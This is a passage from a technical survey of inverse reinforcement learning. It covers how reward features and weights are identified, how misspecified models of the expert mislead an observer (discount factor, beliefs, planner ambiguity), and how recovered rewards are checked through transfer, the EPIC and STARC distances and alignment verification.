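The short reward for a running robot in the previous section came from an automatic search. Baimukashev and colleagues start with a large set of candidate features, made up of measurements of the robot's body and products of two or three of those measurements. They estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is, because under the maximum-entropy model more probable trajectories have higher returns. They then test each candidate separately for a correlation with the log-probability, keep the most strongly correlated ones and fit their weights. This left between 10 and 20 features on four simulated robots.

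Robots trained on these rewards outperformed robots trained on rewards with hand-picked features in all four tasks. For a hopping robot, the average scores were 2,110 and 975, compared with 2,901 for the expert. The selected features are therefore useful for imitation, but they may not be part of the expert's reward, because a feature that only accompanies rewarded behaviour can also pass the test. For the driver in the previous section who cared only about tolls, travel time could pass because faster roads had higher tolls. Fitting the weights may then bring the weight on time close to zero, but only if tolls are among the selected features.

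### Learning features and weights together

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from the difficulty of designing a complete set of features by hand, and learns additional ones from the comparisons that also determine the weights. This can make the reward more accurate, but it affects the interpretation of the hand-coded weights as well. Suppose the commuter's reward is

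−1 × minutes − 2 × dollars + 1 × g,

where g is a learned feature. Define a new feature g′ = g − minutes. The same reward is now

0 × minutes − 2 × dollars + 1 × g′.

A network flexible enough to learn g could equally well have learned g′, and the driver would then seem not to mind spending time. An analyst could prevent this by requiring the learned feature to be uncorrelated with the hand-coded ones. The weights on the hand-coded features would then be the least-squares weights from earlier in this section, which include part of the effect of whatever the hand-coded list omits.

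Shehab and colleagues address an even less constrained problem, in which the reward changes over time and the analyst has no features. Their search for the reward with the fewest changes, mentioned earlier, works backwards from the last step and extends each interval as long as a constant reward can explain the policy within it. This efficiently finds the exact minimum number of changes. It works because the value the agent places on an interval's final state never determines whether a constant reward fits, since adding the same shaping term at every step of the interval can offset any change in that value. More than one reward may fit an interval, in which case the algorithm returns one of them.

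Their other approach is to assume that a small number of features explains the reward at every step. The reward at time t is then

rₜ = U·αₜ,

where each column of the matrix U is a feature and αₜ lists the weights at that time. If we place the rewards for all time steps side by side in a matrix, its rank is the smallest number of features that can produce them. Among all the rewards that fit the expert's policy, Shehab and colleagues therefore look for those with the lowest rank. This is hard to do exactly, so they replace the rank with a related quantity that computers can minimise efficiently.

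Even if this search recovers the true rewards, it does not determine the features or the weights. For any invertible matrix M,

U·α = (U·M)(M⁻¹·α),

so an analyst can replace the features with mixtures of them and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the reward of any action. Suppose a driver loses 1 point per minute on weekdays but doesn't mind spending time at weekends, and always loses 2 points per dollar. Here are two descriptions of exactly the same rewards:

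| Features | Weekday weights | Weekend weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes; dollars | −1; −2 | 0; −2 |
| Minutes + dollars; minutes − dollars | −1.5; 0.5 | −1; 1 |

At the weekend, only the driver's weight on time changes if the features are minutes and dollars, but both weights change if the features are their sum and difference. The two descriptions give identical rewards, so no behaviour in any environment could distinguish them. Observing the expert under other dynamics can often resolve the shaping ambiguity, but not this one.

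If the reward never changes, the search for the fewest features has a trivial answer. The matrix of rewards has rank one, so the only feature needed is the reward itself, with a weight of 1. This description is correct, but a reader can't learn from it what the expert cares about.

Additional constraints can make the features unique. With K features, an analyst could choose K reference situations and require each feature to equal 1 in its own situation and 0 in the others. Only the identity matrix, M = I, preserves this. The choice of situations is a convention, like setting a reference action's reward to zero, and other choices would lead to other weights. Feature traces provide a more meaningful constraint, because a person has said what each feature should measure. For neural-network rewards, EconIRL's documentation recommends comparing the rewards rather than the networks' internal weights,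 since many settings of those weights give the same reward.

### Deriving features from objectives

A person can also choose the features before looking at any behaviour. Shi and Knox's method starts from a task's objectives and the reasons each one matters. It then selects which measurable outcomes to include in the reward, using a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and each outcome has a penalty for drawbacks such as being hard to measure.

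An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover every outcome that matters at the lowest total cost. Suppose hard braking causes worn brake pads, while hard braking and rough roads together cause passenger discomfort. Suppose also that measuring braking costs 1, road roughness 3, wear 3 and discomfort 5. Measuring wear and discomfort directly costs 8, but measuring braking and roughness covers both for 4. If roughness cost 6 instead, the cheapest choice would be to measure braking and discomfort, for a total of 6. A standard network-flow calculation finds the cheapest set efficiently even in large graphs.

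This avoids choosing features by correlation, but it requires a correct causal graph, which Shi and Knox assume is available. If discomfort also depends on cabin temperature and the graph omits this, the algorithm will treat discomfort as covered when it is not. Coverage also doesn't guarantee that a *linear* reward is adequate. If a bump is much more unpleasant during hard braking, no weighted sum of braking and roughness reproduces the discomfort, even though the two together determine it.

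The weights then come from questions about invented trips. The analyst can vary the features of these trips independently, and so can separate the effects of features that always occur together in real driving. But the trips differ only in the listed features. If a person assumes that the cheaper of two trips is also less safe, and safety is not on the list, their answers will make them seem to care less about money than they do.

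## What if the expert is not the optimiser the model assumes?

An observer infers weights from behaviour using a model of how the expert turns a reward into actions. If the model is wrong, the observer can mistake a false belief or a lack of patience for a preference. Some errors are harmless. For example, assuming the wrong temperature rescales all the weights but preserves their ratios. But assuming the wrong discount factor can make a person seem to dislike something they hardly mind. The observer can't avoid these errors by assuming nothing about the expert's competence, because then no amount of behaviour would tell them anything about the reward.

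### Every reward fits every policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner maps any reward to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Every reward belongs to such a pair. For any R, choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The proof is trivial, but it means that behaviour alone rules out no reward. Three pairs are especially simple:

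| Planner | Reward | Description of a commuter who always takes the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy for any reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and drives out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | Gets exactly what they want at every junction |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | Gets the worst available option at every junction |

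The reversal in the last row works for any pair of planner and reward. Given a planner p, the anti-planner −p maps a reward R to the policy p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the anti-planner with reward −R produces the same policy as the original planner with reward R. A driver with weights (−1, −2, −0.5) who plans well behaves like a driver with weights (1, 2, 0.5) who likes delays, tolls and turns but plans as badly as possible.

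In the soft-optimal model, this reversal amounts to changing the sign of the temperature. The policy depends only on Q/λ, so reversing the signs of λ and all the weights leaves it unchanged. An observer who takes λ to be positive assumes that the expert tends towards what they want, and without that assumption behaviour does not determine the sign of any weight.

### Why simplicity does not help

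Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data does little to separate the three pairs in the table, because all three are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a short addition to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a short addition to produce any pair in the table, so none of the three is much more complex than the policy.

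Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. The true pair and the negated pair are therefore about equally simple, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A faithful planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, which suggests that this can't be determined from the policy.

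The arguments for this conjecture are qualitative. The rest of the result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. This restriction seems mild. The tie between the true reward and its opposite does not depend on the conjecture.

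### Three ways to rule out the wrong pairs

The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing beyond simplicity. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation.

One such assumption is that people are partially rational, meaning they get more of what they want than they would by chance. This rules out a driver who loves delays but avoids them, but it still allows one who gets exactly what they want at every junction, though no real person is that rational. The observer therefore has to restrict the reward as well. A feature list can do this, because a reward of 1 for whatever the driver does is not usually a weighted sum of minutes, tolls and turns. A linear model relies on both its feature list and its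 positive temperature to give an answer.

Assuming too much rationality causes a different problem. A soft-optimal model treats mistakes as random, so if a person makes the same mistake every time, the observer concludes that they wanted the result. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an intermediate approach that starts with a flexible, noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Skalse argues that no model of behaviour, including one learned from data, will ever be completely free of error.

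Another proposal is to watch the same person in several tasks, which rules out some pairs of planner and reward. For example, a planner that considers only immediate reward cannot explain why a driver changes route when a road several junctions ahead closes, unless the reward changes too. But more tasks never separate the true pair from the anti-planner with the opposite reward, because both produce the same behaviour in every task. They also can't rule out a planner that ignores the reward, because it can contain a different policy for each task.

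An observer could instead look for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. Alice calls with a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Calling is rational in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites.

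Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But they would have to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the quantities in a human brain. It would be easier to watch Alice play when Bob's cards are visible, though interpreting her play would again require assuming that she tries to get what she wants.

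### Which errors in the model are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how far an expert can depart from the observer's chosen model before the observer infers the wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Their strict test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a weaker test requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

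| What the observer gets wrong | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|
| The temperature, for a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert | The ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, for an expert assumed to be Boltzmann-rational who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The optimal policies |
| Any departure from optimality, for an expert assumed to be optimal | Neither |
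| The discount factor | Neither |
| The transition dynamics | Neither |

(A Boltzmann-rational expert, unlike a soft-optimal one, ignores the noise in its own later choices.)

In the second row's case, the recovered weights can still be wrong. Suppose a driver chooses more consistently at some junctions than at others. An observer who assumes the same noise everywhere can still learn which action is best at each junction, but will overestimate the differences in value where the driver is consistent. The inferred exchange rate between minutes and dollars may then be wrong.

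The result in the third row occurs because an observer who assumes optimality looks for a reward under which only the observed actions are best. If the expert makes one mistake, that reward makes the mistake optimal, so its optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

Skalse and Abate give an example for the discount factor in a later paper. An agent can go from A to C directly or through B. Suppose the reward for moving from A to B rises by 90 points and the reward for moving from B to C falls by 100. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, so they cannot be inferred from behaviour. At γ = 0.89 the loss is worth only 89 points at A, so going through B gains 1 point. Making both changes a thousand times larger raises that gain to 1,000 points, enough to outweigh almost any other consideration.

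*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this can happen no matter how close the two discount factors are, as long as actions affect what happens next. The paper measures the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

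Wrong dynamics can do the same. Take a grid that wraps round at the edges, where an agent that chooses "right" moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions are slippery in the same way. Here are two rewards that depend on where the agent lands:

| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
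| Either diagonal to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Either diagonal to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Choosing "right" earns 1 point on average under both rewards, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0, so the agent behaves the same way under either. An observer who thinks moves never slip will see the agent prefer going right and infer a reward for straight moves to the right. If the second reward is the true one, the observer has its sign wrong. Rewards of the form r(s,a) avoid this particular ambiguity, but their shaping terms still depend on the dynamics.

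These theorems describe the worst case. The counterexample for γ needs large positive and negative rewards that almost cancel, and a short feature list may not be able to produce them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. If behaviour identifies the weights, a slightly wrong γ will normally shift them only slightly, although the shift grows as some combination of features gets closer to being a shaping term.

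Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model guarantees a small error in the reward when the policy changes slightly. For example, a driver who takes the motorway on 50.1 per cent of mornings seems to like it, and one who takes it on 49.9 per cent seems to dislike it, so the ranking of policies reverses even though neither driver cares much. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can consist mostly of a shaping term that has no effect on behaviour.

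### False beliefs look like other weights

An expert plans with the dynamics they believe in. Suppose the commuter with weights of −1 per minute, −2 per dollar and −0.5 per turn thinks that the motorway jams every other day, when it really jams one day in five. The commuter expects it to take 23 minutes instead of 20, which saves only one minute compared with the back streets. At λ = 1, the log-odds of taking the motorway are

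1 − 6 + 3 = −2,

so the commuter takes it on 12 per cent of mornings. With correct beliefs it would be 73 per cent.

An observer who uses the real traffic statistics has to explain this behaviour with the weights. If the observer knows the weights on minutes and turns, the equation 4 + 3w₂ + 3 = −2 gives −3 per dollar. If they instead know the weights on dollars and turns, −4w₁ − 6 + 3 = −2 gives −0.25 per minute. Both models fit perfectly, but the commuter seems to hate tolls if the error goes into the dollar weight, and hardly to mind sitting in traffic if it goes into the minute weight.

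The observer can discover the mistake if the city starts displaying average travel times. The commuter then takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings, but both of the observer's models predict no change. Giving people information and watching whether their behaviour changes can therefore help to separate beliefs from preferences.

Without such evidence, there are too many unknowns to determine from the policy. Rawat and Rust compare the number of probabilities in a policy with the number of quantities that produce it. On the map with 100 junctions and four roads out of each, the policy has 300 independent probabilities, while a driver's beliefs could involve about 40,000 transition probabilities, and the rewards add more unknowns. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn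 directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the dynamics, implicitly make the same assumption.

If the observer knows the reward, behaviour can reveal the expert's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer how players thought the direction of their serve affected their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. For most activities the reward is less obvious, and Rawat and Rust say there is little work on telling false beliefs apart from an inability to optimise.

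### Mistaking impatience for dislike

Suppose a commuter decides each month whether to cycle to work. Cycling takes effort now and improves the commuter's fitness a year later. At λ = 1, the log-odds of cycling are

w_effort + γ¹²·w_fitness.

The commuter's weights are −1 on effort and 5 on fitness, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The log-odds of cycling are −1 + 0.282 × 5 = 0.41, so the commuter cycles in 60 per cent of months.

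An observer who knows the weight on fitness but assumes that γ is 0.95 calculates w_effort = 0.41 − 0.540 × 5 = −2.29. The commuter then seems to dislike the effort more than twice as much as they really do, because the observer has counted some of their impatience as dislike. This can also happen in real data. In the study of doctor visits by van der Laan and colleagues, some of the estimated rewards changed greatly when the assumed discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

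The observer could estimate γ from choices with different delays. Suppose the benefit sometimes arrives after 6 or 18 months, and the commuter knows which delay applies:

| Delay | Log-odds of cycling | Months spent cycling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.66 | 84.0% |
| 12 months | 0.41 | 60.2% |
| 18 months | −0.25 | 43.8% |

The weight on effort cancels when we subtract one row from another, and the weight on fitness cancels when we divide the differences:

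(0.41 + 0.25) / (1.66 − 0.41) = 0.53 = γ⁶.

This gives γ = 0.9, and the weights follow. The calculation works only if the weights are the same for every delay. If the effort had a different weight in each row, any discount factor would fit.

Econometricians have proved more general results of this kind. *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) shows that behaviour generically, meaning in all but exceptional cases, identifies the discount factor together with the payoff parameters, which in a linear reward are the weights. It also shows that behaviour can identify part, and sometimes all, of the payoff function even if the observer does not know the discount factor. But if the payoffs can take any form, behaviour does not identify them. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) identify the discount factor under rational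 expectations, provided the rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

These restrictions can also come from assumptions about the shape of the payoffs instead of a feature list. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) assume, for example, that payoffs always rise with some variable, or rise by less and less. Each assumption yields equations or inequalities that the discount factor must satisfy. Together, these conditions can identify both the discount factor and the payoffs without fixing the payoff of a reference action, and they may identify the discount factor even when the payoffs remain ambiguous.

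Even when γ is identifiable, it may be hard to estimate from the data. If the observer assumes γ = 0.95 and chooses both weights to match the behaviour at 6 and 18 months, the weights are −2.49 on effort and 5.64 on fitness. The model then predicts cycling in 63.6 per cent of months at the 12-month delay, while the true figure is 60.2 per cent. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of monthly decisions, more than one commuter could make in a lifetime. The observer can avoid estimating γ by observing experts whose discount factors are known to differ, as in an earlier section.

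### Learning from people who do badly

An observer may know roughly how good each demonstrator is without knowing why they make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this knowledge in place of a model of noise. They give each demonstrator k a number εₖ and assume that the demonstrator's expected return is at most εₖ below the best possible. For a linear reward this means

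w·μ(π) − w·μ(k) ≤ εₖ for every policy π,

where μ lists the feature expectations. The observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for all demonstrators.

Suppose two commuters have the same weights, and the observer already knows that a minute has weight −1 and a turn has weight −0.5. The motorway is then worth 7 + 3w₂ more than the back streets, where w₂ is the weight on a dollar. The first commuter always takes the motorway and loses at most half a point, so w₂ is at least −2.5. The second always takes the back streets and loses at most one point, so w₂ is at most −2. The observer can therefore conclude that a dollar is worth between 2 and 2.5 minutes, without assuming that either commuter is optimal.

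Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on states and actions that nobody else has tried and loses little enough by doing so. They also show that the observer can recover the rewards compatible with optimal behaviour without seeing anyone close to optimal. For this, the demonstrators must be varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward, and the stated limits on their losses must be close to the actual losses. Kim and colleagues also construct data sets on which a maximum-entropy method with a separate temperature for each demonstrator keeps a constant error, and others on which a ranking-based method has the same problem. Their own error bound can be made arbitrarily small on the same data. Experiments on grids and with language models were consistent with the theory.

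The limits have to be true, however. If the observer says that the back-street driver loses at most half a point when the real loss is one, w₂ can be no higher than about −2.17, which excludes the correct value of −2. The observer cannot infer these limits from behaviour, because they compare what a person does with what the person wants. They are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though they are weaker and easier to inspect than a full model of how people err. A reward of zero for everything satisfies every limit, so the observer still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

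### What people do, say and endorse

The reward that best explains the cyclist's behaviour may differ from the goal the cyclist would state, and from the one they would endorse on reflection. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the first of these, which economists call a revealed preference. The estimate depends on the planner, beliefs and discount factor the observer assumes. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a person who fails to achieve a goal within reach did not necessarily want to fail.

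The cyclist might say that fitness matters most and that the effort is no trouble. Demonstrations do not contain this information, but an observer can ask for it and use it to decide whether dislike of the effort or impatience better explains the missed months. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

On reflection, the cyclist might regard their impatience as a weakness and wish to act as if γ were closer to 1, or they might decide that they were right to skip some months. Their cycling record fits both conclusions, so it doesn't show which goal they would endorse. Philosophers have proposed procedures such as reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they agree. Armstrong and Mindermann consider these proposals underdefined and disputed. In a study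 they cite, some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them, so the goal a person endorses may depend on which arguments they have heard.

The distinction matters more when people are manipulated. If a misleading advert gets someone to buy a product, an observer who assumes the buyer is rational infers that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann instead describe the advert as overriding the buyer's planner and leaving their reward unchanged. Both descriptions fit the sales data, so a company that judges its adverts by sales alone could count manipulation as evidence that it is giving people what they want.

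## How can recovered weights be checked, and what have checks shown?

Analysts usually check a recovered reward by testing whether it predicts behaviour, preferably in an environment they did not use for fitting. Wrong weights can pass this check, and an analyst can often work out in advance whether they would. Comparing the recovered reward with the expert's own is a stricter check, but the expert's reward is rarely available outside simulations.

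### When every compatible reward transfers

Every reward that fits the expert's policy predicts that policy in the original environment, so accurate predictions there cannot distinguish between these rewards. Testing predictions in a new environment can sometimes distinguish between them, and Rolland and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible.

Suppose an observer has a reward that fits two experts in two environments. It differs from the true reward by a function f that is a shaping term in both. In a third environment, this reward and the true one lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when f is a shaping term there too. So every reward that fits both experts transfers to the third environment if and only if every shaping term shared by the first two environments is also a shaping term in the third.

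Rolland and colleagues state this as a comparison of ranks. Their matrix for identification has n columns per expert, where n is the number of states. A third expert, acting in the new environment, adds n columns, and every compatible reward transfers exactly when the rank also rises by n. A larger rise means the third expert's behaviour would rule out some reward that the first two allow. The condition therefore holds when an observer would learn nothing more about the reward by watching the third expert.

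The L and R example shows that recovered weights can transfer successfully and still be wrong. Agents with weights (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2) behaved identically at γ = 0.5, and they still do when one move in five goes wrong, provided they receive w_arrive only on reaching R. An observer who had recovered (2, −2) from an agent with weights (0, 2) would therefore predict its behaviour in the new environment perfectly, even though the recovered w_in had the wrong sign.

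Rolland and colleagues found the same thing on a windy grid with 100 cells and four wind directions (400 states). At each step, the wind pushes the agent one cell further in a randomly drawn direction. Because wind is an exogenous variable, no number of experts can identify the reward. Experts who faced different mixtures of winds still narrowed down the possible rewards, though a fifth expert didn't narrow them further than the first four had. The reward recovered from four experts differed from the true one, but an agent trained on it under a new mixture of winds behaved just like an agent trained on the true reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts were enough because there are four wind directions.

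In their investment model without features, the behaviour of two firms left 247 directions of the reward undetermined, in addition to the constant. The condition for transfer still held for a third firm whose productivity shocks were 15 times as large as those of the more volatile of the first two firms.

A successful transfer tests other assumptions, such as the feature list and the model of the expert, but it gives no evidence about the weights if every compatible reward would have succeeded. A better test uses an environment in which the compatible rewards lead to different optimal behaviour. Raising γ to 0.9 would create such an environment for the L and R agent.

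### When the reward fits only approximately

Rolland and colleagues assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With finite data, a reward can fit two experts almost perfectly and fail badly elsewhere, even when the rank condition for identification holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an agent gets 1 point for each step it spends in one of two states. Its actions don't affect where it goes in the first environment and barely affect it in the second, so it acts almost at random in both. The negated reward therefore fits the behaviour nearly as well as the true one.

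The error matters once the agent has some control. Suppose it can stay in the unrewarded state or move permanently to the rewarded one. At each step, it would make that move 79 per cent of the time with the true reward, but only 4 per cent of the time with the opposite reward. Using the opposite reward leaves its discounted total under the true objective 4.81 below the best possible, averaged over the two starting states.

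Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment's shaping terms form a flat set through zero. Any two such sets share the constants, and θ is the smallest angle between them once the constants are set aside. If both experts fall at most ε short of optimal under the recovered reward, then an agent trained on that reward in any environment falls at most

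ε / (C·sin²(θ/2))

short under the true reward, where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. The bound can also be enormous because C can be tiny. With an entropy bonus, one factor in the bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1−γ), which for four actions and γ = 0.9 is about 17 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real transfer may be far better.

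The paper tested the idea on a grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. A stronger wind made the two environments differ more, increased θ, and made the recovered reward transfer better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action had a different action's original effect.

An observer may also be able to choose where to watch the expert. For linear rewards, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second comes from weight directions that matter in the new environment but that no observed environment reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce it.

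Their algorithm requests each demonstration in the environment expected to give the most information about poorly measured directions. They compared it with simpler methods on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The last two columns describe the ten environments available for learning.

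| Method | All about equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing the most informative environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learn a reward, using each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In both columns, a reward learned from a single environment did worse in new environments than a direct copy of the expert's policy. Only rewards learned from several environments did better than the copy, although the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards transfer better than policies.

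In a second experiment, the algorithm often chose mazes that the expert could not solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can compare it with the recovered one. Training an agent on the recovered reward and seeing how well it does can miss errors, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B, the trained agent still chooses A. The error appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C instead of B.

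Comparing the two rewards number by number would be too strict, because shaping terms and a change of scale leave the optimal policies the same. Gleave and colleagues therefore propose a distance called EPIC, which ignores both. It first adds to each reward R(s,a,s′) the correction

E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. The correction cancels any shaping term v(s) − γv(s′). EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1−ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

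For the agent that moves between L and R, if the random draws are uniform, the corrected reward is ½(w_arrive + γ·w_in) for moving to R and minus that amount for moving to L. At γ = 0.5, the weights (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2) all give ½ for moving to R, so the EPIC distance between any two of them is zero. A distance of zero shows that two rewards have the same optimal policies, but that isn't enough to interpret the weights.

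Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a simulated maze and then trained new agents on them in a second maze where the wall was in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return in the second maze |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.04 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.0 |
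| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.02 | −29.1 |

The adversarial methods train an imitating policy together with the reward. In the original maze, those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. In this test, good imitation was therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was good.

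The Mirage reward equals the true one except near a single spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance in the table comes from transitions of an agent that moves at random and rarely reaches that spot. Adding transitions from an expert, who often gets around the wall, raised the distance to 0.40. A distance therefore tells us little about situations missing from the transitions used to compute it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes a related problem with EPIC, whose correction uses a learned reward's values outside its training data, where they may be inaccurate.

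STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, takes the transition dynamics into account. One version replaces each reward with its advantage under a fixed policy π,

R(s,a) − V(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where V is the value of following π under R. It then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other can do little harm, relative to what is at stake, and a large distance guarantees that it can do a lot. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks this property. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for this version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples can be inaccurate, however. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards came out 0.90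 apart when the true distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked several rewards in the expected order.

Both measures need a true reward for comparison. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This argument is weak if the methods share an assumption. For example, if two analysts both leave tolls off the feature list, the rewards they recover may agree closely and be wrong in the same way.

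### Testing a reward with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short set of questions to test whether a robot would act well by a person's standards. In the simplest case, the person knows their own weights w, and the robot perfectly optimises a reward with weights w′ on the same features. The robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal for w′ is also optimal for w.

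Suppose that each state has a single best action a under w. Let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted feature totals after taking a in state s and then following the person's optimal policy. The robot is aligned if

w′·(Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

for every state s and every other action b. The inequality has to be strict because a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy a weaker one, and a robot with that reward might do anything. The person can apply the test to any robot without working out what the robot would do. If they cannot read the robot's weights, they can ask about its rewards, its values or its preferences between trajectories. Watching its actions alone can never establish exact alignment. But if the person can design the test environments, seeing the robot's full policy in just two of them can verify alignment across an infinite family.

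In the commuter's choice between the motorway and the back streets, the maximum-margin weights from earlier pass this test, even though they imply that the commuter enjoys paying tolls. Passing shows that the robot will choose the commuter's preferred route on these roads, which is all the test was designed to show.

The test also starts from the person's true weights, which inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover. Brown and colleagues suggest first inferring the weights by asking the person questions, then generating the test from the answers. Any mistake in the inferred weights would carry over into the test.

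### Bus engines, taxi routes and language models

Two early applications to people are John Rust's 1987 study of engine replacement and Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 study of drivers' routes. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained with human feedback, which are adjusted to score well on a reward reflecting people's judgements.

| | Bus engines | Taxi routes | Language models |
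|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A bus company's maintenance manager | 25 taxi drivers | Models trained to produce less toxic text |
| Features | Replacing the engine, mileage since the last replacement | Road type, speed, lanes, turns | None with names: a reward model scores the text |
| Identifiability | Rust found the discount factor hard to estimate and fixed it | Not tested | Named as an unsolved problem |
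| Independent measure of the objective | None for running costs | None | The original training objective |
| What the result was taken to show | The costs as the manager saw them | The drivers' preferences between roads | The goal of the training |

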